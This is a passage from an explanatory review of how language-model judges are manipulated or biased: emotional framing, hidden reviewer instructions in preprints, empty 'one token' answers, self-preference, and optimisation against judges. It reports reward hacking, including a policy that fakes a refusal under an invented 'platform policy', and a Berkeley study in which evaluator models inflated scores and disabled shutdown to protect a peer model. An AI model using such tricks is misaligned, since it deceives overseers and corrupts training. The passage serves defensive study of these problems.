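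Emotional tone affected the 2026 judges most. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same way barely changed accuracy. Emotional language is therefore more likely to hurt an answer than to help it, which fits the mathematics study, where appeals to pity worked poorly. But an angry rewrite may also be less clear, and clarity was the better answer's main advantage, so part of the drop may be justified.

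Progress in resisting claimed majorities did not carry over to typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The typical language-model judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much to run. Lukassen and colleagues tested two typed decision models that developers had built on Qwen3.8-27B. The claimed majority changed 26 of every 100 verdicts for one and 27 for the other, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. The study doesn't establish whether the extra training, the lack of a written explanation or something else caused the difference.

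Counting only changed verdicts also understates the effect on these models. In the tests of majorities, tone, order and citations on the worse answer, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. If a developer used that probability as a training reward, the policy could earn a higher reward by using a phrase that never changes a verdict.

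### Labels outside the text

A label attached to an output can influence a judge in the same way as a sentence inside it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then told the judge that one came from a language model and the other from an older program. In other trials, they gave a summary a badge that sounded credible but contained no information. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

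When true source labels changed the verdicts of a judge with a plain prompt, all of the change was towards the summary that the label was expected to favour. When the labels were false, almost none of the change was towards the summary the label favoured, so the judges were not simply favouring one kind of source. These figures give the direction of the change but not its size, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

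To test the effect of assertive writing, Tapwal and colleagues made one summary sound more confident without changing its facts. With a plain prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the more confident version, depending on the judge. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the range to 8% to 14%. This is worrying for patient summaries, because sounding more certain than the study is one of the faults a judge has to catch.

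Their remedy separates evidence from preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. A program locks the notes so that the judge cannot change them.
3. The judge scores both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the winner.

With this procedure, confident wording changed at most 2% of verdicts. The judges also marked 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs as ties, which they almost never did with the plain prompt. Most of the experiments used equivalent summaries, for which a tie is the right answer, so a developer would still need to test whether judges using the procedure detect differences in meaning.

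### Pressure after a verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also gave judges false labels, collected their verdicts, and then revealed the true labels. With the plain prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed. With locked notes, they changed 5% to 22%.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether judges reverse their verdicts when challenged in conversation. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to compare 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Repeating the prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, by saying that experts disagreed, or by arguing for the other answer. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts.

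Some reversals corrected a mistake, but where human preferences were available, most (64%) made the result worse. The judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with people and 45% of those that agreed, but 68% of the original verdicts had agreed. After an appeal to experts, agreement with people fell from 67% to 48%. The judges' confidence ratings were little help in predicting reversals, since all were between 70 and 100. The judges reversed 75% of the verdicts on which the two had originally disagreed, compared with 43% of the others.

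In this first test, every challenge opposed the judge's choice. Dutta and Moharir ran a second test in which the challenge favoured one answer regardless of what the judge had chosen. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but the share that matched the favoured answer fell by 1.8 percentage points compared with neutral reconsideration. These figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured answer and about 11% moved away from it. The judges were therefore about as likely to abandon a choice the challenge supported as one it opposed. They may have treated any challenge as evidence of a mistake, whichever answer it favoured.

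The second test makes the 49% harder to interpret. If about half of its challenges opposed the judge's choice, only about 18% of those succeeded. The direction of the challenge probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the tests, and its wording may also matter. Agreement with people also fell much less in the second test, from 63.7% to 60.5% after an appeal to experts. Both judges are old and belong to the same family, so the results show that challenges can change a judge's choice, but not how often they do so with current judges.

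This problem arises when a developer lets someone dispute a grade, or has the judge review its own decision in a conversation. A program that asks for one verdict and stops avoids it. Recording the first verdict would at least show how often challenges succeed. Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a real error before it changes its mind, but they have not tested this.

### Answers with nothing in them

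Unlike the earlier examples, the "null model" in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) gives the judge no real answer to assess. It is a program that returns the same text for every question, and that text is irrelevant to the questions and serves only to influence the judge. The null model had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval after the correction for length, where the baseline model would score 50% against itself. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another automatic benchmark for chat models, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

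The length correction didn't prevent this because it adjusts only for length. Repeating the runs or checking the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem either, since no ordinary model answers every question with the same irrelevant text. Anyone who read a few of the answers would notice the repetition at once, and a program that looked for duplicates would detect it. But the paper warns that someone could use a language model to produce less obvious versions.

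A developer can look for this weakness by giving the judge a good answer to a different question. This changes the meaning about as much as any edit can, so the judge should reject the answer every time. A judge that fails this test gives unreliable scores even when no text is aimed at it, though one that passes may still be misled by such text.

Some judges accept empty answers that nobody has tailored to them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run went wrong. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the policy had learned to write only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge accepted.

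Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on judges from several companies. Some were only a space or a punctuation mark, and others were short openers in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contained an answer, so a judge's false-positive rate is the share of them it accepted. The table gives these rates on one of the five benchmarks, a collection of questions from many subjects.

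| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Highest for any one response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Omni-Judge, trained for judging | 19.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The correct answer was in the prompt each time, so these judges only had to notice that the response contained no answer. Special training did not always prevent this error. Another judge, trained to check answers, accepted a single space as correct on 66.8% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark. The two judges with the lowest averages also made the error, and o1 accepted one opener 10.8% of the time on a benchmark of open questions. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones, but the test takes little enough computing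 to run on any judge before training.

Larger judges, such as the larger of the two Qwen models, were often more vulnerable. Step-by-step reasoning and majority votes over several runs did not reliably reduce the error and sometimes increased it. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the reference and the response, helped a great deal. This may be because a judge that sees the question works out the answer itself and then credits the response with it, though the result doesn't prove this. The remedy is suitable when the reference contains everything the judge needs, as with a short factual answer.

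Zhao and colleagues also retrained the judge. They took 160,000 labelled responses that other researchers had used to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and added 20,000 responses that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. None of the added responses matched the ten test responses. The effect is clearest for one English opener on the benchmark of open questions. Qwen2.5-7B accepted it 20.3% of the time without special training, 10.9% after training on the original set, and 2.0% after training on the larger one.

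After retraining, the 7B judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses (kappa 0.90), so it had not learned to reject everything. The retrained 32B judge rejected nearly every empty response on the first benchmark, but on the open questions it still accepted some of them about 5% of the time. Even a low rate could matter in training, where a policy has many chances to find a phrase that works. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures such rates before training to predict which phrases a policy will find.

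Scoring a patient summary on separate criteria gives some protection. If the judge has to quote the words that name the comparison group, it will find nothing to quote in an empty reply, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the summary. The program can also reject blank or very short replies before they reach the judge.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

People have also tried to influence AI reviewers outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review or not to mention weaknesses. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in several countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The authors had formatted the instructions so that readers would not normally see them, but software that extracts the text could still pass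 them to a language model.

A co-author of one paper defended the practice as a way to counter reviewers who leave the work to AI even though many conferences forbid it. A co-author of another called it inappropriate. The defence is weak when the instruction asks only for praise, because the author gets a better review if nobody discovers it. The discovery shows that authors tried to influence AI reviewers, but not that any succeeded.

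A hidden instruction relies on the model obeying a command in the text it is supposed to assess, whereas flattery and false expert approval make claims about the quality of the work. Before the text reaches the judge, the developer can solve part of the problem by removing anything a human reader could not see. Visible sentences about the grading will remain, and the developer can handle these with a criterion such as "The summary says nothing about its own quality or how it should be graded." A separate call should check this criterion, so that the judge examines any sentence aimed at the grader directly instead of reading it as background to another verdict. The developer should test that call as well, since the same sentence could also mislead it.

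## Self-preference: judges that favour their own outputs

A judge can favour an output because of which model wrote it, even if nothing in the output was written to influence the judge. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or outputs like them, higher than they deserve. It matters whenever a developer uses the same model, or two closely related ones, to write outputs and to grade them.

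A judge that scores its own outputs higher than another model's isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a model writes and judges patient summaries, and gives its own an average of 4.4 out of 5 and a competitor's 3.9. Its summaries may be better. It may also be able to tell which summaries it wrote and favour them for that reason. This ability is called self-recognition, which means only that the model identifies its own text more often than chance, not that it is aware of itself. Or the judge may favour any text to which it assigns a high probability, whoever wrote it, and a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to text from other sources.

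### A measure that allows for quality

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, allow for quality by comparing the judge's choices with people's. Both see one output by the judge and one by another model, and choose the better one. The measure is

self-preference = (rate at which the judge picks its own output when people prefer it) − (rate at which it picks the other output when people prefer that)

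Suppose a judge picks its own summary in 90% of the pairs where people prefer that summary, and picks the other summary in 70% of the pairs where people prefer the other one. Its self-preference is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A score of 0 means the judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, and a negative score means it underrates its own summaries.

An ordinary win rate can hide this bias. Suppose people prefer this judge's summary in 160 of 200 pairs (80%). The judge picks its own summary in 144 of those 160 pairs (90%) and in 12 of the other 40 (30%), which makes 156 wins, or 78%. Judged by the win rates alone, it seems to underrate its own summaries slightly, even though it wrongly chose them in 30% of the pairs where people preferred the other summary.

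Wataoka and colleagues applied the measure to eight models, using votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.520, and three models had negative scores. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred it (0.945), but picked the other answer in only 118 of the 278 pairs where people preferred that one (0.425). Its score is the difference between these two rates. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. GPT-4 picked its own answer, although people preferred the plain list.

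Part of GPT-4's score may reflect the pairs it judged. People preferred its answer in 88% of them, so the 278 exceptions could include many near-ties and careless votes, where choosing GPT-4's answer is hardly a mistake. The measure controls for which answer people chose, but not for how clear the choice was.

For judges that score one output at a time, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score for quality from the score the judge gives its own output. A developer who uses this method should do the same for other models' outputs, since a judge that scores every model half a point too high is lenient but doesn't favour its own outputs.

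### Recognition or familiarity

The best-known evidence for self-recognition comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Each model also favoured its own summaries, most strongly when the other summary was written by a person.

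To test whether recognition leads to preference, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose in proportion. Models trained on one set of news articles showed the same effect on another. The trained models did not write better summaries, so an improvement in quality can't explain the result.

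Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Among these models too, those that were better at recognizing their own summaries favoured them more. This fits the hypothesis, but the training could also explain it. The models learned to answer "1" or "2" according to some feature of the summaries, and they may have kept using that feature when the question changed to quality. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support a causal link without fully establishing it.

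Wataoka and colleagues instead propose that familiarity explains self-preference, and they measure familiarity by perplexity. A model's perplexity on a text is low when the model gives each successive token a high probability. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of 1/2, and 10 if every token gets 1/10. Most of the judges they tested favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four of six did so more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. This suggests that the judges favoured predictable text, and so favoured their own answers, which are predictable to the model that wrote them.

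This analysis leaves out GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Predictable text may also be clearer or more conventional, which a judge could reasonably reward, although people rewarded it less. Both explanations could be true, since a model might recognize its own work by its familiar wording.

### How much of the preference is deserved

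Neither study could establish with certainty which output was better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality with mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the main analysis used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

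Much of the preference was justified. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong when the other model is right. If its answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs and it always picks its own, 95% of its choices are correct even though it misses all five of its mistakes.

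Stronger models tended to be worse in this respect. Reasoning before the verdict helped, and models trained to reason at length did best.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this control is not enough. A judge that gets a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may therefore misjudge any answer to it, including answers by other models. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to compare it with the same correct answer. They count as self-preference only the difference between this result and the result with the judge's own answer. For tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" means that other language models rated the answer worse.

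The table gives some of their results. The third column is the average probability the judge gave to its own inferior answer, and the fourth is how much higher this was than the probability it gave to another model's inferior answer.

| Judge | Task | Own inferior answer | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multiple-choice questions | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
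| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues first measured exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Even in a repeat of the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. Several of the larger Qwen and Llama models still favoured themselves, though the two largest differences in the table come from only 58 and 20 questions. Reasoning before the verdict gave mixed results under this control and made some Qwen models more biased, which makes the benefit that Chen and colleagues found less certain.

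The dispute is more about what causes the errors than whether they occur. A judge may accept an overclaim in its own summary because it recognizes its own work or because it can't tell what the study supports. The patient reads the same false sentence either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because hiding who wrote the summary won't help a judge that doesn't understand the study.

### Self-preference on separate criteria

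*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether scoring each criterion separately leaves 12 judges less room for favouritism. It used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test, and measured each judge's false-positive rate, or how often it passed an output that failed. It then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

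On the coding tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, so its error rate on other models' code was probably very low, and dividing by a small number produces a large ratio. Harder cases don't fully explain GPT-5's ratio, because it was still between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty. But they did not use the control Roytburg and colleagues recommend. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code, without recognizing the code as its own. On instructions like the one about commas, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

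The bias was much weaker when judges scored separate criteria than when they chose between two answers, but about as strong as when they gave one overall score. On HealthBench, the collection of doctors' rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five judges did, even after adjusting for its general leniency. This difference could change the order of the best models. However, part of it may be ordinary disagreement, because the panel's majority vote is only a stand-in for the truth.

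Judges were more prone to self-preference on negative criteria, which describe faults, than on positive ones, and more prone to it on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. In the dulaglutide rubric, the criterion most at risk would be "Claims that the drug is safe", which also carries the largest weight, so anyone checking a judge on its own summaries should start there.

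### Author labels and disguised authorship

In most of these experiments, the judge had to infer who wrote each output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) separated the effect of authorship from that of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so a judge had no wording of its own to recognize. However, their choices still differed enough for a simple program to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

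Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

Then they added labels saying who had made each selection, some of them false. The same selections scored about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labelled as another language model's. The true source had no measurable effect. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of those labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the others more.

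The effect also appeared on research proposals but was smaller, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Judges also rated proposals labelled as their own slightly less feasible. Labelling outputs with models' real names may have a different effect from labelling them "your own" and "another language model". *UDA* (2025) found that showing real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones.

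Chae and colleagues take the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation, but the evidence is weak. Everyone chose from the same ready-made sentences, and a model's own prose may be familiar in ways that its choice of story elements is not. The result with labels is easier to act on. Developers should remove names and labels, and should not ask a model to grade its work in the conversation where it wrote it.

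Even without labels, a judge may recognize its own writing by its style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five judges compare answers, each with a written explanation, to questions about long passages. They replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The same edits affected the judges much less when neither answer was their own, so the bias seems to depend partly on small cues in the wording.

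A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in its own style, increased self-preference instead of reducing it. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with, which Mahbub and Feng call shared belief. They conclude that disguising answers cannot remove self-preference completely, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct. Swapping words can also change the meaning, for example by turning "may lower" into "lowers" in a patient summary.

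### Judges from the same family and from other families

Shared beliefs can also be a problem when the judge and the writer are different models. Models from the same family often share much of their training data and methods, so they are likely to share some false beliefs. If both have learned to associate dulaglutide with safety, one may add the word "safe" to a summary and the other may accept it because it seems true. The judge can make this error without recognizing the text or preferring its style.

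The evidence on whether judges favour other models from their own family is mixed. In the HealthBench results, the smallest of three Gemma models overrated the other two by about 6 and 8 points, but those two slightly underrated each other. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge image captions and found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen.

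Training data can create a similar connection between models from different companies. A developer might have a large model write thousands of patient summaries, train a smaller model on them, and then use the large model to judge the smaller one. *Preference Leakage* (Li and others, 2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated. The smaller model may have learned to write like its judge, so its score can rise even when its summaries are no better. The developer can also apply Wataoka and colleagues' measure here by treating the smaller model's outputs as the judge's own.

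A judge from another family doesn't grade its own outputs, which removes the most direct form of self-preference. It may also catch mistakes that the writing model's family tends to make. But *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which recommends reserving one family for judging, warns that the bias may persist because different families train on overlapping text. A judge from another family can also still prefer markdown, overlook a missing hedge or make the same errors as other judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several families reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it.

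A weak model from another family could make more mistakes than the model it replaces, because models that are better at solving problems tend to be better judges. The developer should test both on labelled summaries before switching.

### Raising a score to protect another model

A judge from another family may still inflate a score for reasons unrelated to style or shared beliefs. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told models to evaluate other models in a setting where a low score meant deletion. Choi Hyun-jung reports in the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* that some evaluators gave high scores to work with wrong answers. Some also disabled the shutdown procedure or tried to move the other model's data to another server. The researchers call this behaviour "peer-preservation" and stress that the term describes a pattern under particular conditions and does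 not imply that the models have feelings or motives of their own.

When a judge prefers familiar text, the wording of an output affects its score. In the Berkeley experiment, the scores seem to have changed because of their consequences, so a judge might inflate the score of an output it could otherwise grade correctly. A developer can test for this by giving the judge the same summaries twice, once with a statement that a low score will lead to the writer's deletion and once without it. Replacing words with synonyms would not prevent this kind of inflation, but the developer can leave the consequences out of the judge's prompt, since the judge doesn't need them to compare a summary with a study.

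## What happens when a system is optimised against the judge

Even when a judge scores nearly every ordinary output correctly, a long enough search for high scores can find mostly outputs that it overrates.

Best-of-n selection, in which a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, shows how this happens. Suppose a model writes patient summaries whose quality varies evenly from 0 to 1. The judge scores 99 out of every 100 exactly right, but the other is worthless and gets a score of 1 because it contains a particular phrase.

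| Summaries drawn (n) | Average score from the judge | Average true quality | Chance that an overrated summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

Up to about ten draws, the program mostly finds better summaries. Beyond that, the good ones have little room left to improve, while the chance of drawing one that the judge overrates keeps growing. At 256 draws, the average winner gets an almost perfect score from the judge but is nearly worthless. The judge would still be 99% accurate on randomly chosen summaries.

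When a system is optimised against a judge, its score can keep rising after its output has started to get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The classic account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They treated one model's scores as the gold standard, trained other reward models on those scores, and optimised a system against the new models. The new models' scores kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

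An imperfect score doesn't have to produce these curves, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If a judge scores every summary exactly half a point too high, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring summary does no harm. In other cases, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the judge's errors favour outputs that the search can reach.

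### A gold judge and its imitators

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They wanted to find out whether a judge that reasons in writing before scoring is a better target for optimisation than one that scores immediately.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them more the closer their scores were to the gold judge's.

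Next, they trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) as policies with GRPO. The reward was the small judge's expected score. During training, the small judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to about 1,000 requests outside the training set.

Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually received its maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original model. For policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

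A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary outputs did not predict which of these would happen. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Perfect agreement is 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Result by the gold judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
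| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Mixed, and lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Very high scores |

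The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the 4B judge received far higher scores from the gold judge.

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had earned those high scores by learning to deceive the gold judge. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by praise for its own refusal and an invented rule against writing essays about habits. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the response a 9. Its reasoning included the remark "There's no adversarial content." The same strategy appeared throughout the 100 responses from this policy that Liu and colleagues inspected.

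Preliminary runs had produced outputs aimed at the judge, so the researchers had already added a rule against such outputs to the gold judge's prompt, along with special markers to guard against injected instructions. They rewrote the prompt several more times to target this trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that the null model had exploited, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama policy's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's results on this benchmark.

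A further experiment used a judge that compares pairs of responses. Training took about six times as long, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses in a group. Even after a correction for style, Llama 3.1 8B then scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its responses restated the user's request and added requirements that the responses already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which gave Llama's response an advantage over the one it was compared with.

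The reasoning judges probably led to this result because they imitated the gold judge so closely. A judge that copies another judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a policy that fools the copy can fool the original. The third row of the table fits this explanation, since policies trained against judges that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning scored highly only with those judges. A developer who checks a training judge against a stronger judge it has learned from could therefore see both scores rise while the policy stops doing its task, although reading a few responses would reveal the problem.

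The gold judge is a language model, so a high gold score did not prove that a response was good. The experiment also used small policies and judges that have since been surpassed. Nobody has shown that an invented policy would fool the strongest current judges.

### The exploitation rate

An overall score can show that something has gone wrong, but not which part of the task the judge misread. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics, so they could count the judge's errors on each criterion.

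Their main policy was Qwen2.5 7B. They trained it on medical questions in some runs and science questions in others, with a separate rubric for each question. The weak training judge was GPT-4o mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold judge. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same criteria but was not used in training. On the original model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both.

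The researchers tested the policy every 25 training steps. They counted a new credit whenever the training judge passed a criterion that it had failed in the previous test. A new credit was wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that were wrong, with each criterion counted by its weight:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

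Suppose that between two tests the judge newly credits a policy's summaries with meeting criteria worth 40 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 18 of those points. The exploitation rate is 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45. The rate counts only new credits, so it leaves out what the policy could already do. It is also cautious, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it.

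With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's scores climbed steeply, while the panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no safer when trained against the weak judge in medicine, where their rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

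The change in the rate is more informative than its level. Some new credits will be wrong even if the policy has learned no tricks, because it writes a new response for each test and the judge makes ordinary mistakes. A rising rate means that a growing share of the judge's new credits is wrong. This can happen because the policy is learning tricks, or because correct new credits become rarer, as they do when a policy stops improving.

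As a separate check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.316. On this test, the policy trained against the weak judge therefore lost about a fifth of its gain to over-optimisation, but still scored well above the original model.

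### Three kinds of judging error

The four main runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. The examples here use the patient summary to illustrate these kinds.

| Kind of error | Example | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passes a criterion with several parts when the output meets only some of them | The criterion asks for the comparison group and the length of the study, and the summary gives only the comparison group | 36.0% |
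| The judge treats something implied or missing as if the output stated it | The criterion asks for a statement that the other group took a placebo, and the summary says only that the drug "worked better" | 34.6% |
| The judge accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim | The criterion asks for a statement that the result applies to young people with type 2 diabetes, and the summary discusses diabetes in general | 29.4% |

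The prompt required a response to meet every part of a criterion to pass it, so the first kind of error is a mistake by the judge rather than a gap in the instructions. The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar across both subjects and both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the other.

This suggests that the policies mostly learned to write responses that trigger a judge's ordinary mistakes more often. Liu and colleagues instead found a single trick that worked on almost any request. Rubrics may make such a trick harder to find, because a refusal doesn't contain the specific facts that most criteria require. But the medical runs also lasted fewer than 500 steps, while the invented policies in the other experiment appeared after at least 700. The two studies' steps differ in size, so this comparison is rough.

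### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three of the strongest available models at every test is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses have come to resemble the ones it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each question.
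2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average again for the same response.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and take the mean over all responses.

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

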